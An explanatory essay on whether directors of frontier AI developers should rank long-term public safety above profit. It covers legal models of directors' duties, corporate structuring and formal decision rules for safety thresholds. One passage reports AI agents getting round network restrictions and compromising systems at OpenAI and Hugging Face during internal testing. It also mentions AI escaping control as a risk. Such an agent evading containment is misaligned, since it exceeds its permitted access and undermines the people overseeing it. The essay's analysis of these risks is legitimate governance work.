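# Ranking long-term public interests above other interests in the duties of AI developers' directors

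## What do company directors owe, and to whom?

Directors' duties are the part of company law that governs how the people in charge of a company use their power, and for whose benefit. They apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, as they do to other companies. But an AI developer's decisions may affect people who never bought a share or a product, including people not yet born. This raises, in a new setting, the old legal question of whether directors should put the long-term public interest, meaning what is good for the public over decades or longer, ahead of the interests of investors, staff and customers.

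Most existing law does not require company directors to rank the public's long-term interests above other interests. Some legal systems have directors focus on shareholders' interests, and others have them weigh many interests in no fixed order. A few proposals, and the rules of one large AI company, put safety or the public first.

### Companies, boards and shareholders

A company is an organisation that the law treats as a person. It can own property, sign contracts, borrow money and go to court in its own name. Shareholders supply capital in return for shares, which usually carry votes and a claim on any profit the company pays out. Their money is at risk, but they do not run the business. They usually elect a board of directors, which sets strategy, hires and fires the chief executive, and oversees the managers who do the daily work. Directors manage the company under the law of Delaware,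 the US state where most large American public companies are incorporated, according to the legal guide *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023).

Directors control other people's money, and the law guards against abuse of that power mainly by imposing duties on them. Delaware's introduction to the subject, *The Delaware Way*, describes two. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company's best interests rather than their own. A director who had the company buy her house at twice its value would breach it. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what managers give them. A bad result does not by itself breach either duty.

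Directors owe these duties to the company (in Delaware, to the company and its shareholders), not to everyone the company affects. *Sustainable Directors' Duties and Reasonable Shareholders* (Tjio, 2023) points out that this makes it hard for outsiders to hold directors liable. A good deal therefore depends on what "the company" means. A company cannot itself feel richer or safer, so lawyers have had to decide whose interests count as the company's.

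### Why courts rarely overrule a board

Judges seldom ask whether a board made the right decision. Delaware's business judgment rule is a presumption in the directors' favour. If most of them had no conflicting interest, took due care and acted in good faith, a court will leave their decision alone, even if it turned out badly. To overcome the presumption, shareholders need evidence that the directors were uninformed, acted in bad faith or were not pursuing the company's best interests, according to the leading case, *Aronson v. Lewis* (Open Casebook). Carelessness is not enough unless it amounts to gross negligence, and a company's charter may excuse directors from paying damages even for that, though never for disloyalty.

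There are limits. The Delaware courts found a real question of personal liability in a claim against the directors of the Walt Disney Company, because the shareholders alleged something worse than negligence: that the board had exercised no judgment at all over the hiring and departure of an executive, Michael Ovitz. (The directors eventually won at trial.)

The usual justification is that shareholders would not want timid directors. Business decisions carry risks that no amount of care removes, and a board that expected a judge to review each failure with hindsight would avoid risks worth taking. Judges also doubt their own competence to assess business decisions. English law reaches a similar result for a different reason. The High Court judge Trower (2023) explained in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* that the main English duty depends on the director's state of mind, so a director who honestly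 but unreasonably believes a decision is best for the company does not breach it.

This leniency protects cautious boards as well as reckless ones. It also means that a duty can require more than a court will enforce.

### Four models of whose interests count

Suppose an AI developer has finished a model that it expects to sell well, but its safety staff want more tests before release. The tests would delay income and might let a competitor release a model first. If the model proves dangerous, most of the harm will fall on people who are neither shareholders nor customers.

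Arguments about directors' decisions often treat three separate questions as one: which interests count as reasons, how directors should settle conflicts between those interests, and who can complain if the directors get it wrong. Many laws answer only one of these questions.

**Shareholder primacy** is the view that directors should run the company for its shareholders' benefit. In Delaware's version, directors may consider other interests only as a means to that end. According to Leo Strine, a former chief justice of the state's supreme court, directors must make shareholder welfare "their sole end" (quoted in the legal magazine Delaware Lawyer, 2022). So the board in the example must not delay the model purely to protect strangers. It may delay if it believes that a dangerous release would bring lawsuits, lose customers or provoke harsh regulation, and that avoiding these outcomes is worth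 more to shareholders than an early launch. If a statute requires the tests, the company must run them regardless of this comparison, because directors may not have it break the law for profit.

It is debatable how strictly American law holds to this. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the US Supreme Court said that corporate law does not require for-profit companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. A board that wants to delay can also nearly always justify doing so as in shareholders' interests, and the business judgment rule will then protect its decision.

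**Enlightened shareholder value** is the British variant. Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, who in an ordinary company are its shareholders. In doing so, they must "have regard" to a non-exhaustive list of matters: the long-term consequences of a decision, employees, relations with suppliers and customers, the community and the environment, the company's reputation for high standards, and fairness between members. The body that reviewed company law before the Act had also put forward a bolder option it called pluralism, in which directors would balance the interests of a range of stakeholders (anyone whose interests a company affects). Collison, an accounting researcher at the University of Dundee, records that the review kept shareholder primacy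 instead. Keay (2007), in *Tackling the Issue of the Corporate Objective*, reads the section as, in effect, a statutory statement of what companies are for.

Under section 172, directors must consider other interests, but only as a means of benefiting the members. The AI developer's board must therefore consider what an unsafe model could do to the public and to the company's reputation. Directors must do more than pay lip service to these interests, according to the government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*. But according to the same notes, they are not liable for a failure of process that would not have changed the decision. After considering the public, the board must still choose what it honestly believes will best serve the members.

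In *ClientEarth v Shell*, ClientEarth, an environmental charity with a handful of Shell shares, argued that Shell's directors had mismanaged the risks of climate change, and that their general duties included a duty to give climate risk "appropriate weight". Mr Justice Trower disagreed. He held that directors decide how much weight to give each consideration, and that ClientEarth's version of the duties treated climate risk as if it had "an overriding status". A court would presumably also reject an attempt to read a priority for safety into the ordinary section 172 duty of an AI developer's directors.

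**Pluralist stakeholder models** treat the welfare of employees, customers or the public as an end in itself, so directors can benefit these groups even when this is worse for shareholders. Many US states have "constituency statutes" that permit directors to consider other groups, and some expressly state that no group need come first. Connecticut's statute once required directors to consider other groups, but a 2010 amendment made this optional. India's Companies Act of 2013 requires directors to act in the best interests of the company, its employees, its shareholders and the community, and for the protection of the environment. Dutch law, which requires directors to serve the interest of the company and its connected business, also broadly fits this model.

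A pluralist board may treat danger to strangers as a reason in itself to delay a model, and under a mandatory version of pluralism it must. But pluralism doesn't tell the board how much income to give up for public safety. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) show in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that the American statutes don't settle who counts as a stakeholder. Nearly all name employees and customers, fewer than half name society at large, and only those of Arizona and Texas name the environment. It is also unclear whether the statutes cover people in distant countries or future employees and customers. These groups are important cases for an AI developer. After the same discussion, one board could delay the model out of concern for the public and another could release it at once, and both could have complied with their duties.

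**Companies with a stated public purpose** give their directors a different goal. Where a British company's purposes include something other than its members' benefit, section 172(2) puts those purposes in place of the members' benefit. The explanatory notes give charitable companies as an example, but add that any company can have "unselfish" objectives that prevail over its members' interests. Directors of such a company must pursue the purpose for its own sake. Other interests, including shareholders', count only as far as the purpose allows. If the company exists partly for its members and partly for something else, the directors decide in good faith how far each aim applies, so they still have to weigh one against the other. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company, must always balance shareholders' returns against other interests and a stated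 public benefit.

The directors of an AI developer founded to make AI safe for humanity would have to ask whether delaying a release serves that purpose. If it does, lost profit would not justify refusing to delay unless profit is also one of the company's purposes. But much depends on how the purpose is worded. Directors of a company founded to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible could read its purpose as a reason to release early.

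### The shareholder and stakeholder debate

Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, traces the modern argument to the *Harvard Law Review* in the early 1930s. Adolf Berle held that managers should use their powers only for the benefit of shareholders, and E. Merrick Dodd replied that a company has a social function as well as a profit-making one. The economist Friedman (1970) gave the best-known defence of Berle's side in *A Friedman doctrine*. He argued that an executive is the owners' agent, and that one who spends their money on social goals is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, without being elected or having special knowledge of the problem. He made an exception, often forgotten, for companies whose owners set them up for a charitable end, such as a hospital. Their managers should pursue that end instead of profit, because Friedman objected only to managers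 choosing the goal themselves. In 1984 the management scholar R. Edward Freeman gave Dodd's side its vocabulary. He defined stakeholders as all who can affect a company's purpose or are affected by its pursuit, and urged managers to take account of them.

Bebchuk and Tallarita oppose stakeholder governance, though they say they want to protect stakeholders. They argue that enlightened shareholder value recommends the same decision as shareholder value in every case. Pluralism, they say, differs in theory but relies on directors' discretion, and directors' pay and careers give them little reason to favour anyone at shareholders' expense. They also think pluralism makes directors less accountable and weakens demand for laws that would protect stakeholders. The economist Colin Mayer objected that they were asking which arrangement is most profitable, when they should ask which is best for society.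 They replied that they had also asked which is best for society and had reached a different conclusion from his. Their argument about incentives is strong against a law that merely allows ordinary directors to favour other stakeholders. It is weaker against a company that fixes in advance whose interests come first and has people with no financial stake choose the board, since both steps change directors' incentives.

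### Who can complain

Directors owe their duties to the company, so a claim for breach belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to bring it. Because boards rarely sue their own members, company law lets shareholders bring a "derivative" claim on the company's behalf, within narrow limits. In Britain they need the court's permission to continue the claim, and Trower dismissed ClientEarth's application without a full hearing on permission.

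Stakeholders who hold no shares usually cannot sue directors for breaching their duties. South African law lets trade unions bring derivative claims, and Canadian courts may allow any "proper person" to do so, but such rights are unusual, and most supporters of stakeholder governance have not asked for them. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that when no stakeholder can sue and courts defer to the board anyway, it makes little practical difference whether a statute permits or requires directors to consider stakeholders. Under most versions of all four models, a member of the public who feared the developer's new AI model could complain to a regulator, or sue the company after being hurt, but could not ask a court to enforce the directors' duty.

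## Why might the long-term public interest come first at an AI developer?

The case for putting the public first at an AI developer rests on four premises. A developer could do more damage than it could pay for, and limited liability leaves the public to bear the rest. The company makes many of its most important safety decisions before product rules apply, and lawmakers work more slowly than AI engineers. These premises are mostly sound, but they support prioritizing catastrophe prevention much better than prioritizing the public good in general.

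### Damage that nobody could pay for

The prospect of paying damages normally gives a company a selfish reason to be careful, but that reason weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of the problem in cases of environmental damage. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. That is more than sixteen times what Anthropic was worth in June 2026, which was $965 billion according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

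Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested, but they do not owe the company's debts. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model early, at a 1% risk of causing $16 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $160 billion, so the release is much worse for society than waiting. But the shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so their expected loss is only $10 billion, and they come out $10 billion ahead in expectation. The public bears the other $150 billion of expected damage, and probably more, since much of the company's value consists of hoped-for profits that the disaster would wipe out.

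In the extreme case, an AI disaster would leave nobody to sue the developer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, records the complaint that this leaves developers with "privatized profits but socialized harms". Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so they gain nothing as shareholders from preventing harm beyond that amount. The usual advice that safety is good for business therefore holds only up to that point.

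### Decisions taken before the law applies

Most of the choices that make a model safe or dangerous come well before its release. Teodora Groza, who writes on the governance of AI companies, argues in *Musk v. Altman* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the most important decisions are what to research, how much risk to tolerate and when to slow down, and that product rules cannot govern them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions.

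Harm can also come before release. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives the examples of a system escaping control and a thief stealing one to help build weapons. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a milder case that has already happened. Between May and July 2026, during internal training and evaluations, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got round network restrictions at OpenAI and compromised parts of its systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

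There is a legal gap, but it is narrower than Groza suggests. Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is sold or used. But *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a developer can bring a system under the Act by putting it into service for its own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that signatories to a European safety code must also assess systemic risks during development. Elsewhere, it finds laws whose main reporting duties begin only when a developer makes a model available to a third party.

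Legislators could close such gaps given time, but Dario Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly while AI advances quickly. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has a stake in the matter, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein, two law professors with no such stake, are also doubtful about regulation. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), they point out that regulators know less than the companies do, may come to see things the industry's way, and cannot easily follow research abroad. Governments that want AI for military use may not try to restrain it.

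A board could accept all four premises and still give public safety heavy weight without ranking it first. The case for ranking it first rests partly on how boards behave under pressure. Next quarter's revenue is close and easy to count, while a catastrophe is remote and experts disagree about how likely it is. Directors who may trade safety against revenue will find it easy to discount the danger a little with each decision.

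### Weiss on "aligned structuring"

Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, has examined companies built on this reasoning. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), he coined the term "aligned structuring" for ways of dividing control and profits so that public interests take priority over profit in decisions about AI. His main examples are OpenAI and Anthropic. He is sceptical of the idea.

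Weiss distinguishes two incentive problems. "Greedy shareholders" put returns above all else and may pressure or sue directors who spend money on safety. "Greedy directors" disregard dangers to the public in pursuit of profit. The two companies tried to address these problems by giving power to outsiders with no financial stake, choosing legal forms that let directors consider more than shareholders' interests and, in OpenAI's case, capping investors' profits. Weiss asks whether such measures make decisions safer, and whether the lost innovation harms society more than the measures help it.

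His first doubt about outsiders concerns money. He imagines a start-up whose controllers care only about society. Its product would be worth 5 to society as it stands, or 15 with an added safety feature. An investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the company releases the product at once. Society would get 0 if the company closed, so the controllers release the less safe product, and society gets 5 instead of 15. They would refuse only if the product were harmful on balance without the feature. Big technology companies that supply computing power have similar leverage, and so do founders whom the company cannot replace. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, adds employees and suppliers with a stake in future profits, whose leverage would remain even if shareholders had less power.

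Weiss also distinguishes conflicts of interest from lack of competence. Outsiders have less reason to take risks with the public's safety, but they know the technology less well than its inventors. They may miss a danger, or block a safe product because they distrust the founders who vouch for it.

Capping investors' profits can give them a reason to oppose safety measures. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and two shareholders own half each. A safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by avoiding lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because of its cost. An owner whose profits aren't capped expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. If the other owner's payout is capped at $50 million, that owner gets $50 million in the good case and $45 million in the bad one, and so expects to lose $2.5 million. Caps also don't restrain investors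 who want something other than profit from their shares, such as early access to the technology. Deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, according to data Weiss cites.

Weiss thinks the choice of legal form matters little. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can defend safety spending as good for business, and start-up investors rarely sue, because they want founders to keep coming to them. Founders who worry about greedy directors can write a veto over safety decisions into the charter or a contract. Weiss comes no closer than this to proposing a structure. His main advice is that policymakers should find out who actually holds power in a company before they require or rely on a structure like this.

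Weiss calls the concept "fragile" and describes considerable drawbacks. Investors who cannot control a sale of the company will pay less for its shares. Founders may work less hard if outsiders can remove them over a debatable safety question, and staff may prefer a rival's uncapped shares. These problems slow the development of useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Famous start-ups can withstand them, but most start-ups cannot.

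Weiss's argument is stronger against a rule for every AI start-up than against one for the few frontier developers. It also relies on the business case for safety, which doesn't cover damage beyond the company's value. Weiss notes that a shareholder agreement not to sue would not protect directors who deliberately sacrificed shareholders' wealth for safety. A duty to put safety first would protect them. It might even deter the threat from the investor in his example, who would have to destroy its own investment to carry it out. Such a threat makes less sense against a board that legally can't give in. If the investor left anyway, society would lose a useful product.

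### Would regulation do the job better?

Regulation binds every company in the jurisdiction and does not depend on directors' good intentions. The Harvard legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), said that innovations in company structure "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

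Lawmakers could also deal directly with damage that a developer could not pay for. If they made insurance compulsory and premiums reflected the risk, a developer would pay each year for the danger it created, before any disaster. The article in Lawfare proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot cover, which would give each a reason to watch the others. Such rules would make even a board that cared only about profit more cautious.

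But these schemes need legislation, and no insurance fund could pay for the worst outcomes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts a related point that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales made in reply to Friedman. They argued that regulation can't make companies pay for all the harm they cause, and that preventing harm is sometimes much cheaper than repairing it. Their example is that not burning coal is more efficient than cleaning the air afterwards. Regulators also rely on people inside the company to notice and report danger.

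Regulation can work alongside a duty to put the long-term public interest first. Groza suggests compulsory internal safety boards, regulator-appointed observers, or "golden shares" that give public authorities a say in key decisions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would consider lighter regulation for companies with stronger governance, though they warn that regulators could do too little if a company's structure looks impressive. Putting the public first is a poor replacement for regulation, but that does not justify directors putting profit first until regulation arrives.

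### Who gave directors the right to decide?

Friedman objected to unelected executives pursuing social goals, and his objection applies more strongly to directors who claim to act for all humanity. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call these directors "self-appointed mission guardians". They lack accountability to investors and incentives tied to results, so they may do too much as well as too little, harming both investors and the mission.

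Gadinis (2026) argues that the most consequential choices about AI, including training, safety testing and deployment, happen inside companies. Directors already make these choices without a public mandate. A board that accepts a risk to strangers for profit has no more democratic authority than one that refuses it.

A board also needs less authority to avoid endangering people than to decide what would be good for them. If it delays a model because the model might help someone make a biological weapon, it relies on a view almost everyone shares. But releasing a model because the board thinks mass automation will improve human life is a decision voters might reasonably want to make themselves. Even a cautious board must judge how much risk is too much, so the objection remains. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest letting the government appoint one or a few directors, but not a majority. Rosenbacke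 and colleagues would have companies record every consequential decision, with the name of the person who made it and any warning that person overrode.

### The less careful rival

If a developer's board delays its model for more tests and a competitor releases an equally dangerous one a month later, the developer loses income and the public avoids the danger for only that month. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see no benefit for humanity in one laboratory's caution if its peers race ahead, and they expect profit-seeking rivals to attract more capital and hire away its engineers.

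In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must improve their most capable models more slowly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report both statements, along with industry leaders' view that none of them can slow down alone. Financial commitments add to the pressure, because a company with large bills cannot easily stop selling. An estimate cited in the same paper puts Anthropic's agreements for computing power at up to $517 billion over the eleven months to August 2026.

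A developer can do much of what a safety priority requires without falling behind its competitors. For example, it can guard its models against theft, monitor its agents, or publish the name of the person who can halt a training run. One careful company can also reduce the total danger. If five developers each run the same small, separate risk of causing a disaster, and one of them removes its own, the total risk falls by about a fifth. A developer that delays alone achieves least when the danger comes from a capability that every developer will soon have.

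A board that puts the public first must also consider rivals. It might conclude that the public is better off with a careful company at the frontier than with that company out of business. This could be true, but a board could make the same argument for almost any release, and a priority that permits every release has no practical effect. Rules that bind all developers are a better way to deal with competition. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it.

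### Shareholders who own a piece of everything

Shareholders may want catastrophic risks reduced anyway. An index fund holds shares in hundreds or thousands of companies, so it gains little if one of them profits by damaging the rest. As Rose notes in the *Columbia Business Law Review*, a growing number of scholars conclude that fund managers should make companies bear the costs they impose on others in the portfolio. *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* extends this reasoning to rare catastrophes. The reasoning is most persuasive there, because no investor can diversify away from a global disaster. If the theory is right, directors could serve such shareholders by avoiding catastrophic risks, and nobody would need to rank the public above shareholders.

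Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, tested the theory on climate change and found three weaknesses. Most companies are private or have a controlling owner, so index funds have little influence over them. The funds bear only a fraction of the social cost of climate change, and their managers run dozens of funds whose interests conflict.

The first weakness is serious for AI. Anthropic had only just filed to go public in June 2026, and a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business. The second weakness would remain even if index funds owned both companies. A fund would consider the fall in the value of its shares, but most of the people a disaster could kill own no shares in the fund, and neither do future people.

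### What "long-term public interest" could mean

"Long-term public interest" may mean the future of people alive now, the welfare of future generations, or the survival of humanity. Directors who interpret the phrase differently can reach opposite decisions from the same facts.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has shown how far apart the answers can be. Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live. On that basis, cutting the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, by a single percentage point would justify delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counted only people alive today. In his simplest model they have 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years, unless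 it killed everyone at once. If *x* is the probability that it does, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. When he allows for safety to improve with time, waiting often makes sense, but typically for less than ten years. For many assumptions he favours moving fast to build the technology, then pausing briefly before its full use.

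Two boards could both truthfully say that they put the long-term public interest first and still disagree about whether to delay superintelligence. They might agree that it carries a 10% risk of extinction and that a century of research would halve that risk. The board that counts future generations equally would wait, but the one that counts only present people would not, because almost all of them would be dead before the century ended.

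Bostrom deliberately leaves the interests of future generations out of his later paper, so it isn't his final verdict on what to do. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still regards it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A developer's board could quote it in the same way. About 170,000 people die every day, and directors who believed their next model would speed up medicine could present any delay as a failure to save lives.

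Human survival is a narrower goal than the welfare of future generations. A company that cared only about survival could accept a disaster that killed millions, provided that humanity recovered, or a lasting tyranny under which people went on living. But the welfare of future generations depends on survival. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the Australian minister Andrew Leigh described extinction as the loss of "the entire future stream of welfare", and he thinks even a small probability of it deserves special treatment for that reason.

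### Safety first or mission first?

A charter can avoid some of this ambiguity by ranking safety first, so that preventing serious harm from the company's own models comes before revenue and other aims. Ranking a broad mission first would instead put the company's whole public purpose, such as making sure that AI benefits humanity, before revenue.

Under a safety priority, a board with a finished model would ask whether it was safe enough, and the possibility of earlier cures would not justify skipping tests. Under a mission priority, the board would weigh those cures against the danger. Investors' profits would no longer decide the matter, but the directors would still have to weigh one public interest against another, and the rule would not specify how. OpenAI combines the two ideas. Its mission takes priority in decisions on safety and security, while directors balance interests elsewhere,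 according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

If directors must put safety first, someone has to decide what counts as safe enough, because no model is free of risk and a rule that demanded perfect safety would forbid every release. A strict standard could also keep useful products from people who need them. Directors could even cite safety as a reason to move faster, if they believe they must build the most capable models to study the dangers those models pose.

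However, the four premises mainly support the narrower rule, because they concern damage that a company will never have to pay for. A developer whose model helps to cure a disease can usually charge for it, so its directors need less encouragement to pursue cures than to prevent catastrophes.

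## How does ranking interests differ from weighing them?

A board that weighs public safety against profit will accept more danger if the profit is large enough, while a board that ranks safety first won't, at least in principle. But "safety first" can describe several rules, which can lead boards to different decisions from the same facts.

### Four decision rules

Suppose a board estimates the profit, *P*, of each option and the probability, *r*, that the option will cause a public disaster that does *H* dollars of damage. The expected harm is *r* × *H*, the average damage if the company could take the same gamble many times.

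Under a weighted sum, the board gives each dollar of expected public harm a weight, *w*, and chooses the option with the highest value of

*P* − *w* × *r* × *H*.

With a weight of 1, a dollar of expected harm to the public counts as much as a dollar of lost profit, and with a weight of 0, harm to the public doesn't count at all.

Under strict ranking, the board compares risks first and uses profit only to break ties:

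choose the lowest *r*; if two options have the same *r*, choose the higher *P*.

A threshold rule needs a cap, *c*, on the risk:

discard every option with *r* > *c*; among the rest, choose the highest *P*.

Conditional priority adds a trigger, *T*:

if *T* holds, put safety first; otherwise, weigh.

Putting safety first could then mean either strict ranking or a threshold, so a charter that uses a conditional priority has to specify which.

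### One release, three answers

A hypothetical developer has finished a model that could cause $500 billion of public harm. More testing would reduce the danger, and most of the useful tests take only three months. Delaying release by a year would lose the company so many customers that it would make a loss.

| Option | Profit | Risk of disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $2.0bn | 0.30% | $1.50bn |
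| Delay three months | $1.2bn | 0.10% | $0.50bn |
| Delay one year | −$1.0bn | 0.09% | $0.45bn |

A board that weighs would score immediate release at 2.0 − 1.5*w* and the three-month delay at 1.2 − 0.5*w*, in billions of dollars. The three-month delay beats immediate release when

1.2 − 0.5*w* > 2.0 − 1.5*w*,

which means *w* > 0.8. The one-year delay scores −1.0 − 0.45*w*, and it beats the three-month delay only if *w* is above 44. So a board that counts public harm at full value waits three months, and a board that counts it at half value releases now.

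Under strict ranking, the board picks the one-year delay because 0.09% is less than 0.10%. The extra $2.2 billion this costs the company doesn't affect the choice. A cap of 0.2% rules out immediate release but allows both delays, and the board then picks the three-month delay because it earns more.

Limited liability has the same effect as a low weight. If the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders bear at most a fifth of the damage, so they choose as if *w* were 0.2 and prefer immediate release. The three-month delay would benefit them only if the company were worth more than $400 billion.

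### What sets off a conditional priority

Suppose the same board normally weighs public harm at half value, but its charter requires strict ranking whenever a trigger applies. If the trigger is any decision to release a new model, the board must wait a year. If the trigger is a risk above 0.5%, it does not apply here, and the board releases at once. The two outcomes differ by a year and $3 billion, even though the board's values and estimates are the same in both.

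Many triggers depend on a description rather than a number. OpenAI has a conditional priority of this kind, which puts the mission first in decisions on safety and security. In the invented case, a board with such a rule would have to decide whether choosing a launch date is a safety decision or a commercial one, and it could reasonably call it either. A narrow trigger can also miss the decision that created the danger. If the board halves its testing team in January to save money, it might class this as a budget decision, even though the cut may make every option for the release riskier by June.

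Two releases in April 2026 show how much a trigger can matter. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared how OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies treated models that could carry out cyberattacks. In one test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI put the model in the "High" category of its safety framework, which led to extra safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was more capable, completing the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered nothing under that policy. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily.

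### Weights can justify anything

Any weight below 0.8 on the public's interests supports releasing the hypothetical model now. A board that wants to release it can choose 0.7, or more likely no number, and still truthfully report that it weighed those interests.

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) objected to this kind of reasoning in ethics. He called it "intuitionism", the view that there are several basic principles of justice and no explicit method for settling conflicts between them, so people balance the principles as seems right to them. Rawls did not think this irrational, and he accepted that a mathematical function might describe the weights someone uses. But describing weights does not justify them. If people cannot explain their weights by reasonable ethical criteria, he wrote, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end". He added that this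 does not matter much in practice if everyone's intuitions are similar, but an investor and a safety researcher on a developer's board may well have very different ones.

Critics of stakeholder governance and Dutch critics of unguided weighing make a similar complaint. Higher wages may mean higher prices for customers, and *Interpretations of Stakeholder Theory*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that stakeholder theory cannot settle whether the workers' gain or the customers' loss matters more. Miller (2025), in *Stakeholder Theory and the Challenge of Welfare Economics*, adds that boards claiming to follow the stakeholder model do not analyse the effects on everyone's welfare before they decide.

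Defenders of weighing reply that boards do this all the time. A law firm's memo, Lawdragon's *A Framework for Consideration of ESG and Stakeholder Governance* (2020), describes balancing interests and risks as the core of business judgment. This is a good reply for ordinary decisions. A board that chooses a bad site for a factory will usually find out, and the company will lose money. But if the developer in the example releases its model immediately, nothing terrible will happen 997 times out of 1,000, so most boards that made this choice would conclude from experience that they had been right.

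A company could make weighing stricter by fixing the weight in advance. If its charter required directors to give a dollar of expected public harm at least as much weight as a dollar of lost profit, they could not choose immediate release. But someone would still have to express deaths, or the loss of a free society, in dollars.

### The price of strict ranking

Strict ranking does not need a weight or a dollar value for a human life, but it requires directors to give up any amount of a lower interest for a trivial gain in the top one. In the example, the company gives up $2.2 billion to reduce the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, which prevents $50 million of expected harm. The company therefore gives up $44 for every dollar of harm it prevents. It could probably have made the public safer by spending the money on research or security. If the board could also choose never to release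 the model, at no risk, strict ranking would require that instead.

The best-known philosophical version of ranking avoids this result. Rawls proposed putting principles of justice in a "lexical" order, named after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. People must satisfy the first principle before they turn to the second, so they don't need to balance the two. But Rawls warned that this works only if the top principle makes definite, limited demands that people can fully meet. Otherwise the lower principles never apply. He put equal basic liberties first, which he thought a society could achieve. If he had put the general welfare first, no other principle would ever have applied.

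A duty to make the public as safe as possible fails Rawls's test, because a developer could always do more, but a duty to keep the risk of catastrophe below 0.2% might pass. Rawls's lexical priority is therefore closer to a threshold rule than to strict ranking as defined here. He was also writing about the basic institutions of a society, which are very different from a product launch. Even for those institutions, he thought a lexical order could not be strictly correct in general, though it might be a good approximation under special conditions.

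Under uncertainty, a strict ranking also tends to need a threshold. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asked how absolute duties, such as a duty never to punish an innocent person, apply when nobody is sure of the facts. If the duty applies whenever there is any chance of a violation, courts can never convict anyone. If it applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies. The remaining option is to choose a probability at which the duty takes effect. An absolute duty not to cause a catastrophe has the same problem, since no AI release is certain to be safe or certain to cause one.

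Some philosophers defend lexical priority against this criticism. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a patient. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% for one drug, 1% for another and one in 100 million for the third. If a death counts as infinitely bad, so does any chance of death, and the drugs rank equally, which is absurd. Smith proposes scoring lives and lesser goods on separate scales and ignoring risks below a certain level. He credits both ideas to Chad Lee-Stronach, whose *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical priorities can guide risky decisions.

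Separate scales solve the doctor's problem, but ignoring small risks still requires a cut-off. Smith would base the cut-off on how abnormal an outcome would be, rather than how improbable. This may be sensible for a drive to the pharmacy, but it seems dangerous for AI, where a board might dismiss a disaster as abnormal just because nothing like it had happened before.

### Where to put the cap

A threshold rule avoids both the vagueness of weighing and the excessive sacrifices that strict ranking can require, but its outcome depends heavily on where the cap is set. In the example, a cap of 0.3% permits immediate release, and any cap from 0.1% to just under 0.3% leads to the three-month delay. A cap of 0.095% requires a one-year wait, and a cap of 0.08% rules out all three options. The board therefore needs a good reason for choosing 0.2% over 0.3%.

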